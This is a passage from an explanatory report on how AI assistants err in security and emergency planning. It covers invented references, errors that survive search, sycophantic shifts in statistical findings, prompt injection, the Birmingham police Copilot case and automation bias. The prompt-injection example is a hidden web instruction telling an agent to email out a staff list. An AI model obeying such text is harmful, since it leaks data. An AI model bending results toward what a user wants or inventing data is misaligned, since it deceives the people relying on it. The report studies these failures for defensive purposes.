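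The contradiction is as worrying as the error, because two colleagues who asked Grok the same question at about the same time could have received opposite instructions in the same confident tone. Users also reported that the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results contained false information about the warnings. Google replied that its search updates quickly from new web pages and that it now showed a dedicated alert to people searching about the tsunami. The danger passed without major damage, and The Star does not report that a chatbot's answer harmed anyone.

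Officials can also pass on a chatbot's mistakes, giving false information the authority of an official warning rather than leaving it to compete with one. In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias came ashore on the US Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager in Alabama published a graphic of where a jet of violent wind might strike. He had made it with a chatbot to draw attention to the risk in his county, but it was wrong, Laura Myers of the University of Alabama told Bittle.

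Bittle reports that most emergency management agencies do not allow staff to use generative AI, but Myers and most other experts agree that its use is probably already widespread. A ban that staff ignore may be worse than allowing limited use, because nobody will admit that a graphic came from AI.

These cases show that a chatbot with access to current posts and web pages can still get the status of a warning wrong, and a false all-clear is about the worst mistake it could make. They do not give an error rate, since nobody counted the correct answers. The manager can put the phone numbers and web addresses of the warning authorities in her plan now, and tell staff to rely on those. During the evacuation, an assistant could still recalculate arrival times when a driver phones in a delay, or keep the list of who has reported safe, because both tasks use facts her own staff have just supplied.

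## What mistakes do AI assistants make, and why?

AI assistants invent facts, misread sources, leave things out and lean towards the answer the user seems to want. Web search has made them much more accurate about recent events, but they still make all of these mistakes. Detailed, plausible errors are the most dangerous because nothing in the text shows that they are wrong.

### Precise but wrong

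Sheves nicknamed each of the four combinations on his grid of precision and accuracy. Suppose the security manager asks when the checkpoint on the airport road closes, and the correct answer is 17:30, half an hour before the curfew. The table gives an invented example of each kind of answer.

| Nickname | Precise? | Accurate? | Example answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Lunatic | no | no | "Checkpoints never close, because they are bridges." |
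| The Generalist | no | yes | "It closes some time before the curfew." |
| The BS Artist | yes | no | "It closes at 17:50 on weekdays and 17:15 on Sundays." |
| The Expert | yes | yes | "It closes at 17:30 every day." |

Nobody would act on the Lunatic's answer. The Generalist's answer is too vague for a timetable, so the manager would phone someone for the exact time. But she might copy the BS Artist's answer into her plan, and soldiers would then turn back a convoy that arrived at 17:40.

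A driver who gives an exact time has probably seen the barrier come down, but a language model can produce an exact time even if neither its training text nor its search results contained one. The BS Artist's answer looks just like the Expert's on the screen, so the manager has to check an answer before she can place it on the grid.

False precision is most likely when a user asks for more detail than the evidence contains. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) examines research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report. One of them, Step Deep Research, tended to fabricate data when it lacked the facts to fill a required structure. If the manager asks for a district's risk score to one decimal place, she may get 7.3 even when the assistant has only two old news stories about the district.

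### Invented facts and references

A model learns to continue text plausibly, but it learns little about a fact that appears only once or twice in its training text. It can still produce a plausible name, date or casualty figure without having learned the real one. Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang argue in *Nature* that models would make such errors even if their training text contained none, according to the website Live in the Future. They also blame the tests that developers use, which reward guessing. If a wrong answer loses no marks, a model has no reason to leave a blank.

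Models differ a lot in how often they guess. Live in the Future reports results from AA-Omniscience, a test of expert knowledge. When GPT-5.5 failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 86% of the time instead of declining to answer. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figure was 36%.

AI assistants can easily invent references because references follow a pattern. An assistant could support a claim about the airport road with "embassy notice, 12 March" and a plausible web address, even though the embassy published nothing that day. Such inventions have reached official documents, including a police report that cited a football match that never took place.

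Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses cited by ten assistants and research agents. They counted an address as probably invented if it did not work and the Internet Archive had no copy. Between 3% and 13% of each system's addresses were probably invented. The rate was 10.7% for the two research agents together and 4.8% for the assistants with search, but the agents differed widely, with 13.3% for Google's and 3.5% for OpenAI's. Google's agent also cited the most pages, about 113 per question, so a long list of references does not indicate quality.

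These were mostly models from 2025, and the problem has a simple remedy. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links and let them correct their own answers, the share of dead links fell below 1% for all three. A working link shows only that the page exists, so the manager still has to read the page.

AI assistants often invent academic references. In the tests reported in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), ten models invented between 11.4% and 56.8% of their references. *GhostCite* (2026) reports a range of 14% to 95% for 13 models and says that online search did not consistently help.

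### Errors that survive a search

An assistant with search can give a wrong answer because its source is wrong, old or about something slightly different, or because the model misreads the source. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such errors occur with fresh news. For two weeks in February 2026, six chatbots answered multiple-choice questions about stories the BBC had published that day in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% of the 2,100 questions right, and three others scored above 90%. On the North American questions, turning off search lowered the chatbots' accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points.

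In a one-day comparison, removing the answer options cut the chatbots' accuracy by 16 to 17 points on average. The manager's questions never come with five options, so she should expect accuracy closer to what the chatbots achieved without them.

Most errors in this test occurred because the chatbot hadn't found the right source. Only 3% came from misreading the right source. In 39% of the errors, the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough, and in another 33% it had found a source on the same subject with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indian sailors at 7% of the world's merchant crews, but a chatbot answered from English-language sources, which gave 10–12%. An assistant could make the same mistake if the manager asked how many people police arrested in the northern town yesterday and it found last week's figure for the whole province.

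Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other five languages. When answering in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. BBC stories are relatively easy to find, so chatbots would probably do worse on stories from a small local radio station.

On some harder research questions, AI assistants now go wrong mostly after the search has found the right document. *Question's Gambit* (2026) traces 79 wrong answers by GPT-5.5 to the step that failed. The search missed the right document in only three cases. In 53 cases, the document was in the results, but the model neither opened nor cited it. In the other 23, the model opened or cited the document but still got the answer wrong.

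Combining documents creates further errors. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three research agents stage by stage, comparing sentences from each stage with the material that stage had received. Stages that handled one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sentences, while a stage that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%. Many of these mistakes were missing or incomplete citations rather than false statements, and the judging model's ratings matched human reviewers' only about three-quarters of the time, but the gap is still large enough to act on.

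Suppose one notice closes the northern bridge to lorries, and another says that traffic will use the river road during repairs. An assistant that merges them could report that the bridge is closed to everyone. The manager can reduce this risk by asking for a separate summary of each notice and comparing the summaries herself.

### Omissions

AI assistants can miss important information because they have to end a search at some point and leave details out of a summary. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, GPT-5-mini failed mainly because it stopped searching too early or skimmed what it had found. For example, an assistant might read two reports that the airport is open and stop before finding the airline's notice cancelling Friday's flights.

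Checking every sentence in the draft would not reveal the cancellation. It helps to ask the assistant which results it did not open and what it found but left out, although its answer may be incomplete too.

### Agreement with the user

Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often like answers that agree with them, so models can learn to agree with users. A model also tends to accept the assumptions in a question, for example that the army had a role in the fuel shortage.

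Suzgun and colleagues tested this by slipping a false detail into questions about real news. Four chatbots answered 88–96% of ordinary questions correctly, but only 19–70% of these. GPT-5 did worst, accepting the false detail 64% of the time. Each chatbot got 100 of the altered questions, all in English. The researchers wrote them to mislead, so everyday failure rates should be lower, though people in a crisis do mix up names and dates.

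A user can also influence the answer by revealing which conclusion they want. *Intelligence Without Integrity*, by the business-school researchers Ryan Allen and Aticus Peterson, tests this on data with a known answer. They invented five years of price records for 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged with others. The mergers raised prices by 7–10% in three of six departments and had no effect in the rest, so the average rise was about 4.2% by the end of the period. The effects built up slowly amid seasonal swings and random noise, so finding them took some statistical skill.

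The fourteen models came from four companies:

- **OpenAI:** GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Mini, o3 and o4-mini
- **Anthropic:** Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Claude 4 Sonnet
- **Google:** Gemini 3 Pro, 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash
- **xAI:** Grok-4 and Grok-4 Fast

Each model could write and run code, and in each run it received one of three requests. The neutral one asked it to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. The other two began "I want to show that" and went on to say either that hospitals raise prices or that they do not. Allen and Peterson ran each request 30 times per model, or 15 times for Google's. They then repeated everything with the hospitals relabelled as shops, for 2,160 runs in all.

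They measured a model's "intelligence" by how close its estimates came to the true effect in each department when the request was neutral, and its "integrity" by how little those estimates shrank when the user wanted to show no effect. They calculated the shrinkage as (N − P) / N, where N is the average estimate after the neutral request and P is the average under pressure. A fall from 4% to 1%, for example, is a shrinkage of 0.75.

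The most accurate models were often the least stable. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all cut their estimates sharply when the user wanted to show no effect. Requests to show a rise tended to push estimates up. Newer models were generally more accurate and less stable than older ones, and the relabelled data gave the same overall pattern. Allen and Peterson suggest that a model that can identify several ways to analyse the data, and infer which result the user wants, has more ways to reach that result.

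The trade-off is less clear-cut than the paper's title implies. The researchers counted a conclusion of "no effect" as an estimate of zero, so a model that moved from "a small rise" to "no clear rise" could look as if it had abandoned its whole finding. Stability also isn't useful without accuracy, since a model that always answered 15% would be perfectly stable and wrong. The researchers tested only one kind of statistical task, whereas most of the manager's questions involve no dataset. Even so, the results are a good reason to keep the director's preference out of the request.

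### Different answers to the same question

The software that runs a model usually picks each fragment of text partly at random, and one early choice can change the rest of the answer. For example, an analysis that includes attempted robberies may show crime rising, while a second run that includes only completed robberies may show it falling, with no obvious mistake in either.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) measured how much such choices matter. Four models, two versions of Claude and two of Qwen, tested three claims, each on its own dataset. One claim was that football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, another was that AI help makes programmers slower, and the third concerned television news and political views. The researchers told the models what quantity to estimate but let them choose the method. They also varied the instructions,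 some of which were sceptical, neutral or enthusiastic, while two versions told the model to search for results that supported the claim.

Another model checked 4,946 runs for invented results and faulty methods, and 3,303 passed. Even among those, runs on the same data gave different answers about whether the claim was true. On the television question, the results differed even in the direction of the effect. The differences came from ordinary decisions, such as which other factors to adjust for and which years to combine.

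The instructions made a large difference. Compared with the sceptical version, the version that pushed hardest for support raised the share of runs that backed the claim by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on the programming question. The automatic check reduced the gap but did not close it.

Just telling the model that the claim was plausible or implausible had only a modest effect. This seems to conflict with *Intelligence Without Integrity*, where a single sentence strongly affected the leading models. One possible reason is that Bertran and colleagues also told every model to be rigorous and to base its conclusions on evidence. This is a guess, since the two studies also used mostly different models, but a manager can easily add such an instruction.

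Human experts disagree in the same way. When 29 teams of researchers analysed the football data in an earlier project, 20 found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. That project took a great deal of coordination, but anyone can quickly rerun an AI analysis and keep the result they like. If one run in five would support keeping the northern office open, a director who asks up to five times has about a two in three chance of getting that answer at least once (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67).

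A single answer is therefore one of several the assistant could have given, and the user cannot see the others. For an important question, the manager could ask five times in new chats, with the same neutral wording, and keep all five replies. If the replies differ, she should look for the choice behind the difference, such as whether to count attempted robberies, and make that choice herself. If they agree, the assistant is consistent, but all five replies could still be wrong.

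### Planted material and hidden instructions

Hidden instructions, like the white text in Kanoulas's example, can work because a model receives the user's request and the documents it has fetched as one stream of text. It has to rely largely on its training to treat the request as an instruction and the documents as information. This attack, called prompt injection, is more serious against an agent, which can act on the hidden instruction. For example, an attacker could hide a line on a hotel's website instructing the manager's overnight agent to email her staff list to a stranger.

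Newer models resist this much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside content in the company's own automated tests, up from 96.23%. The share of attacks that worked fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480. But OpenAI also trains its models against automated attacks of this kind, so an unfamiliar attack might succeed more often. Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, someone who made 300 attempts would have a nearly even chance of succeeding at least once.

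Planted falsehoods are a different problem, because they contain no instruction for the model to resist. Suppose the governor's staff set up three local news sites that all falsely report that the northern road is safe. An assistant could summarise them faithfully and still mislead the manager. Assistants vary in how well they choose sources. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2026) compares four assistants on 100 claims about subjects that attract misinformation. Perplexity used the most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited unreliable ones more often on sensitive topics.

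Dover, writing for Centrum Balticum, considers even the most sophisticated systems highly vulnerable to manipulation by adversaries. He recommends testing them by feeding them false material. Few developers of investigation tools seem to do this. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, which reviews 74 studies, reports that researchers had tested AI investigation agents only under friendly conditions.

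### Current error rates

No single hallucination rate applies to all AI assistants, because each test counts different errors. The table compares three tests from 2026.

| Test | What counts as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Suzgun and colleagues: same-day news, with search | choosing the wrong option out of five | 4.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, 15% for GPT-5 |
| Rao and colleagues: cited web addresses | an address that probably never existed | 4.8% for assistants with search, 10.7% for research agents |
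| HalluHard: long answers on law, medicine, research and coding | mainly a false reference, or a claim that its source does not support | about 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 with search, 60% without |

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of the three to a country assessment. It tested models with deliberately difficult questions, many on obscure points, and followed each with further questions in the same conversation. GPT-5.2 Thinking with search had an error rate of 38.2%, according to The Decoder. A common error was to cite a real and suitable source for a detail that was not in it. Errors became more frequent later in a conversation because the models built on their earlier mistakes. The manager should therefore start a new chat when she finds an error, instead of correcting it and carrying on.

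Nobody has a good figure for how often AI assistants hallucinate in security work. More than 20 of the studies reviewed in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* raise hallucination as a concern, but only one measured it from start to finish in a system built for such investigations. That system's hallucination rate was 4%, under favourable conditions that others could not reproduce.

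Some failures have clearly become less common. The best systems answered about 95% of questions correctly in the news test by Suzgun and colleagues, up from about 60% in a similar test in 2022. Models with a link checker now cite few dead pages, and attacks that use hidden instructions succeed much less often.

There is less sign that AI assistants now attribute fewer unsupported details to real sources, or make fewer errors when merging documents. The tendency to agree with the user was worse in the newer models in *Intelligence Without Integrity* than in the older ones. However, apart from OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra, most of these results come from models released in 2025 or early 2026, and today's best models may do better.

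### Why agreement between models is weak confirmation

The manager might put the same question to three assistants and trust the answer if they agree. Suppose each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on only one in 1,000 questions (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

AI assistants' errors are not independent, because the models learn from much of the same text and search the same web. Suppose three assistants each get 10% of questions wrong, and half of each assistant's errors come from false or misleading pages that all three find. All three would then be wrong together on at least 5% of questions. They may also give the same wrong answer, since they took it from the same page.

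Suzgun and colleagues saw this with the Hindi questions. Chatbots from all four companies gave similar wrong answers, apparently because their searches led to the same kinds of English-language sources. But the chatbots did not always rely on the same sites. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while Claude never did. Agreement between assistants is stronger evidence when they have used different sources and those sources did not copy each other.

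The manager should therefore compare the sources behind the answers before she counts them. If three assistants all rely on the governor's press release about the northern road, a driver who used the road this morning would add much more than a fourth assistant.

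## Do human reviewers catch the mistakes?

Human reviewers catch some of an AI assistant's mistakes but miss others, including some that a phone call would expose. In a well-documented British case, Microsoft Copilot invented a football match, and the error passed through several levels of a police force and reached a public safety panel. Experiments with professionals are more encouraging, but they mostly test a choice between two answers, which is easier to check than a long report.

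### How Birmingham came to ban the away fans

The English football club Aston Villa was due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. West Midlands Police rated the match high-risk, with good reason. In early September it had received intelligence of calls among some local people to "arm themselves", and the war in Gaza had led to persistent protests. Even so, the force at first planned for the away fans to attend.

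Birmingham City Council was responsible for the final decision and took advice from a safety advisory group, whose members came from the council, the police and other local bodies. Within the police, a gold commander set the strategy, a silver commander turned it into a plan, and bronze commanders each ran one part of the operation, such as intelligence.

On 1 October, a West Midlands officer held a video call with Dutch commanders about the disorder in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi played Ajax. Nobody recorded the call. The officer took notes by hand, turned them into an email and discarded the originals. After the call and a review of official Dutch reports, the force came to oppose admitting the away fans.

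Two official accounts cover what happened next. Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, gave his preliminary findings to the Home Secretary in a letter, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026). The Home Affairs Committee, a group of MPs, published its findings in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

The silver commander briefed the advisory group orally on 7 October. Cooke found nothing materially wrong with this briefing, apart from another officer's mistake about the number of Palestinian flags burned in Amsterdam.

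Two days later, the group's chair asked the police to explain their reasons more clearly, and the gold commander replied by letter on 10 October. The letter contained inaccurate statements and gave an unbalanced account of how different groups had behaved in Amsterdam. The Home Affairs Committee later learned that some of the letter's material came from an AI search.

On 16 October, after another oral briefing, the group decided that Maccabi's supporters should get no tickets. The officers who gave the briefing did not repeat the letter's errors. But Cooke points out that the gold and silver commanders would have had the incorrect information in mind when they decided what to recommend.

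The decision caused an outcry, and the Prime Minister called it wrong. The chair then asked the police to set out their evidence in writing, for what he called "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". In the report sent to the group on 24 October, the silver commander wrote that Maccabi had last played in Britain against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, a match that never took place. The group did not lift the ban.

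The invented match therefore cannot explain the original decision, which the group had made eight days earlier. Some accounts obscure this timing. The headline of Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* attributes the ban to the error, and the IOPC, the police conduct watchdog, says the 24 October briefing "underpinned" the ban. The briefing may have helped keep the ban in place, since the group was supposed to be considering the matter afresh.

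Other AI material could have influenced the original decision, because the letter of 10 October came before it. The extent of any influence is hard to judge because the MPs saw the evidence about Copilot in confidence and did not publish a list of the claims that came from Copilot.

### Eight inaccuracies

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report of 24 October, and the invented match was only one of them.

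| What the police wrote | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in Britain against West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers over several days | Dutch commanders said 1,200, and the force's own records of their briefing said about 2,000 |
| More than 200 of the travelling fans had links to the Israeli army | The force had run several sources together and stated the result as fact |
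| 500–600 fans apparently set out to target Muslim communities | Some fans targeted individuals, but not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one flag pulled down, and official reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentions an assault on one driver |
| They threw innocent members of the public into the river | Somebody threw a Maccabi supporter into a canal |
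| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Cooke's letter links only the match to Copilot. The MPs concluded that some key claims about Amsterdam also began with a Copilot query, but people clearly made some of the mistakes themselves, such as the figure of 5,000 officers. The Dutch commanders told inspectors they had mentioned 5,000 officers in connection with a different match, in Paris. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs the figure was a "professional assumption" about the total over several days.

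The seven errors about Amsterdam all made the disorder or the Maccabi fans look worse, and one presented a victim as an attacker. If the mistakes had just been careless, some would probably have made the disorder or the fans look better. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, had influenced the force's assessments. He found no evidence that antisemitism played a part.

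A ban on Copilot would certainly have prevented one of the eight errors, and perhaps some of the others, but it would not have changed the force's readiness to believe the worst about these fans. People who already expect trouble are poor reviewers of a draft that predicts it, whether a person or an AI wrote the draft.

### The checks that failed

The police had a correct answer before anyone used Copilot. In the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Guildford said an officer had searched the national police football system for earlier matches and found nothing relevant. Mark Roberts, the national lead for football policing, confirmed that the system held nothing about Maccabi playing in Britain. He said the team had played there, but nobody had recorded any incidents.

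The empty result was useful because it suggested that earlier visits had passed without notable trouble. Paul Kohler, one of the MPs, asked why the officer had not stopped there. An AI assistant makes it easy to keep searching, since it can give a date and an opponent even when a database returns nothing. Checking West Ham's fixture list for November 2023 would have shown within a minute whether the match took place.

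The force's intelligence bronze commander, whose job was to gather and assess information for the operation, had no part in preparing the report. Some of the material in it never went through the force's intelligence staff. Cooke concluded that the force had not properly validated everything it relied on. He also noted that it had asked only the Dutch police about Maccabi's fans, although the team had played in other countries more recently.

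Several people outside the intelligence staff could still have caught the errors:

- **Senior officers.** The most senior level of the force approved the report. Guildford confirmed to MPs that nobody had gone back to the Dutch police to check the figure of 5,000.
- **The advisory group.** Its members accepted the original recommendation on so little evidence that they had to ask for more afterwards. The Home Affairs Committee criticised them for not questioning claims about events that were on the public record.
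- **The police and crime commissioner.** This elected official, who oversees the force, told MPs he was satisfied with Guildford's confidence in the intelligence. In the same session, he quoted at length from a Dutch report that contradicted it.

Another police unit had reviewed the force's intelligence and decision-making, but its review was dated 21 October, three days before the report reached the group. The police had not checked the report with their Dutch counterparts. The Sunday Times obtained a copy, contacted the Dutch police and reported on 23 November that they did not recognise parts of it.

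Each of these people could reasonably have assumed that someone before them had checked the facts. They had no reason to look for an AI error, because they did not know that anyone had used AI. Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban*, a record of a Commons debate, reports that the force was considering AI at the time but had not yet authorised it. Staff who use a tool without permission have a reason not to mention it, so reviewers don't know which sentences to check first.

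### The denials and the investigations

The force then took more than a month to tell MPs where one sentence had really come from. On 1 December, Guildford told them that the invented match came from "social media scraping" and denied that AI was responsible. On 6 January 2026, he said "We do not use AI" and that an officer had "basically googled" the last match. His assistant chief constable, Mike O'Hara, also said nobody had used AI.

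Another member of the force told inspectors otherwise, saying the match came from a Copilot search and calling it "an AI hallucination". On 12 January, Guildford wrote to the MPs to correct his evidence. He apologised and said he had honestly believed his earlier answer, based on advice he had received. The Home Secretary said she had lost confidence in him, and he took early retirement that month, as Harris (2026) reports in *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban*.

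The MPs accepted in February that Guildford had not misled them on purpose. They found that nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence on 6 January, although others in the force knew by then. But they had asked him about AI five weeks earlier, and they criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" in not finding out. A chief constable will learn little by asking his staff about a source if nobody has kept a record of it.

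The inspectorate published its final report in September 2026. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), the report repeats the finding about Copilot and recommends stronger checks on intelligence work that uses AI. West Midlands Police has since barred AI from similar work.

The misconduct investigation continues, and by 26 August 2026 the IOPC had notified five people that it was investigating their conduct. It is investigating three of them for possible gross misconduct: Guildford, a staff member, and the senior officer who led the work on the report. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The other two are senior officers under investigation for possible misconduct.

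These are allegations, and the watchdog stresses that they may not lead to disciplinary proceedings. Most of them concern review rather than the use of AI. For example, Guildford may have failed to ensure that the report was properly scrutinised, and the officer who led its preparation allegedly failed to make sure it was accurate.

### Automation bias

One case can show that reviewers sometimes fail, but not how often. Researchers have studied that question for decades, mostly as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that people with this bias discount information that contradicts that output.

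Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as the security manager would if she copied a false closing time for the checkpoint into her timetable. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as the manager would if she forgot the dam upstream because the assistant had not listed it as a risk.

People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine. If the assistant correctly warns that the second convoy will miss the curfew, but the manager ignores the warning because the assistant was wrong about a bridge last week, her review makes the plan worse.

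*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes one of the largest experiments on security tasks, now several years old. The experiment tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had a few seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. They could then change their answer after seeing a recommendation, which was sometimes wrong and supposedly came from either an AI system or a human analyst.

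People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew the most. If the same pattern holds for AI assistants, managers should worry more about enthusiastic new users than about people who have never used one.

### Cadets and pathologists

In 2025, the researchers repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey.

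The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did. They switched nearly twice as often for an adviser that had been extensively tested as for one still in testing, while the public treated the two almost alike. Whether the adviser was an AI system or a person made little difference to either group.

In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice against the picture. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI system's advice in 9% of these trials, and the cadets did so significantly less often.

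Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the difference, though they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Another explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who cannot tell one aircraft from another has little reason to reject advice. If so, a reviewer who knows the northern district well may be more useful to the manager than one who knows a lot about AI.

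AI mistakes can still mislead experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and then received an AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate from one side of 25% to the other to agree with the AI. This corrected their own mistake in 29 cases, but in the other 38 they had been right and the AI was wrong.

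Overall, the experts had nine more wrong answers after changing their minds than before. A more accurate AI system would have produced a better net result. The 38 cases make up about 7% of all the assessments, but that total includes assessments in which the AI was right, so the experts accepted more than 7% of its wrong advice.

The experts did not make these mistakes more often under time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth. In a crisis, a manager with ten minutes to approve an evacuation message may be no more likely to accept a bad suggestion than on a quiet day, but she may end up further from the right answer when she does.

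### When reviewers do better

Reviewers seem to do better on tasks from their own job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers 13 studies that looked for automation bias, nine of which found it. Many of those nine gave unfamiliar tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend, to paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own job.

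This is encouraging for security teams, whose staff have to live with the results of a bad plan. But the officers in Birmingham were experienced professionals doing their own jobs, with their reputations at stake. A personal stake makes people check claims they doubt, but it may do much less to make them check claims they already believe.

The effort required also affects whether reviewers correct mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI. Home Office caseworkers also faced extra work when checking interview summaries that had no page references.

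*Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises earlier research on people, reports that an assistant's explanations can make over-reliance worse. They help when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone. For example, the manager can quickly check a link to the embassy notice that closed the road, but she would have to investigate the road herself to test three fluent paragraphs on why it is probably closed.

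People also rely less on an AI system if they have to decide before they see its recommendation. The pathologists and the aircraft spotters decided first, but some of them still gave up correct answers. Deciding first lets a reviewer compare her answer with the machine's, but she still has to work out which is right.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that, in a study of clinicians, selective prediction, in which an AI withholds its less certain answers, made automation bias less harmful overall but increased false negatives. In security work, a false negative would be a real threat that the team dismisses.

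More accurate assistants may also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who finds that the first 30 claims in a draft are correct is unlikely to check the next one as closely.

### People and AI together

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled more than 100 experiments to test whether a person and an AI system together do better than either alone. On average, people with AI help did better than people without it, but worse than the person or the AI system alone, whichever was better.

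People and an AI system together tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the system. When the AI system was more accurate, the combination tended to do worse than the system alone, presumably because people overruled it when it was right. Combinations also did worse on decisions than on creating content, such as text.

These experiments predate today's assistants, which outperform most people on many more tasks. A reviewer can still improve a forecast or a country assessment when she has information the assistant lacks.

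Later studies have only partly answered the question. The experiments with cadets and pathologists both suggest that skill at the task affects how people use advice, and that even experts abandon some correct answers. But participants in both experiments knew which answer to examine, whereas a person reviewing a country assessment first has to work out which of its many sentences might be false.

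### Forty claims and one reviewer

Simple arithmetic shows why that is difficult. Suppose the manager's assistant drafts a country assessment with 40 factual claims, each with a 3% chance of being false. Assume for now that the errors are independent, so one false claim doesn't make another more likely. The chance that all 40 are true is 0.97⁴⁰, or about 30%, so the chance of at least one false claim is about 70%.

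If a colleague reviews the draft and catches 60% of the false claims without adding errors, each claim's chance of being false and still in the draft falls from 3% to 1.2%. The review helps, but about 38% of such 40-claim assessments (1 − 0.988⁴⁰) would still go out with at least one false claim.

| Share of false claims that the reviewer catches | Average number left in the draft | Chance that at least one is left |
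|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2 | 70% |
| 60% | 0.48 | 38% |
| 80% | 0.24 | 21% |
| 90% | 0.12 | 11% |
| 96% | 0.05 | 5% |

These figures are assumptions. Some tests of AI assistants have found error rates higher than 3%, and nobody has established that reviewers of security documents catch 60% of errors. They might catch more in a short bulletin about a familiar town and far fewer in a long report about a place they have never been.

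A second reviewer who also catches 60%, and whose misses are unrelated to the first reviewer's, would cut the risk from 38% to about 17%. But two people who read the same draft in the same office will probably overlook many of the same things. If the second reviewer misses everything the first missed, the risk stays at 38%. The layers of review in Birmingham seem to have been closer to this, since the people involved received the same story about Amsterdam and did not check its sources.

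The errors may not be independent either. Suppose the 40 claims come from ten web pages, four from each, and a bad page makes all four of its claims false. If each page has a 3% chance of being bad, the chance of at least one false claim drops from 70% to about 26%. But an assessment with any false claims would have at least four, and they might all support the same wrong conclusion.

The 60% figure also doesn't show which errors get through. Suppose half the false claims are obvious, such as a bridge placed in the wrong country, and half are plausible, such as a checkpoint said to close at 17:50. If the reviewer catches 90% of the obvious errors and 30% of the plausible ones, the average is 60%, but seven out of eight remaining errors are plausible. The reviewed draft contains fewer errors, but a reader is much less likely to notice those that remain.

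Improving the assistant can reduce errors more than improving the reviewer. If each claim had a 1% chance of being false, an unreviewed assessment would contain an error about 33% of the time, slightly less often than the weaker assistant's draft after review. A team might therefore gain from a more accurate assistant even if its staff became careless, as Lyell and Coiera's review suggests they could. But the team would then depend almost entirely on the assistant, and an unfamiliar country or a planted story could raise the error rate without anyone noticing.

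The manager needs to be surer of some of the 40 claims than of others. Perhaps only eight, such as whether the bridge is open and when the last flight leaves, would change what the director does. Without review, there is about a 22% chance that at least one of those eight is false. If the manager traces each of them to its source and catches 90% of the errors, the chance falls to about 2%.

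## Which judgements should people keep, and why?

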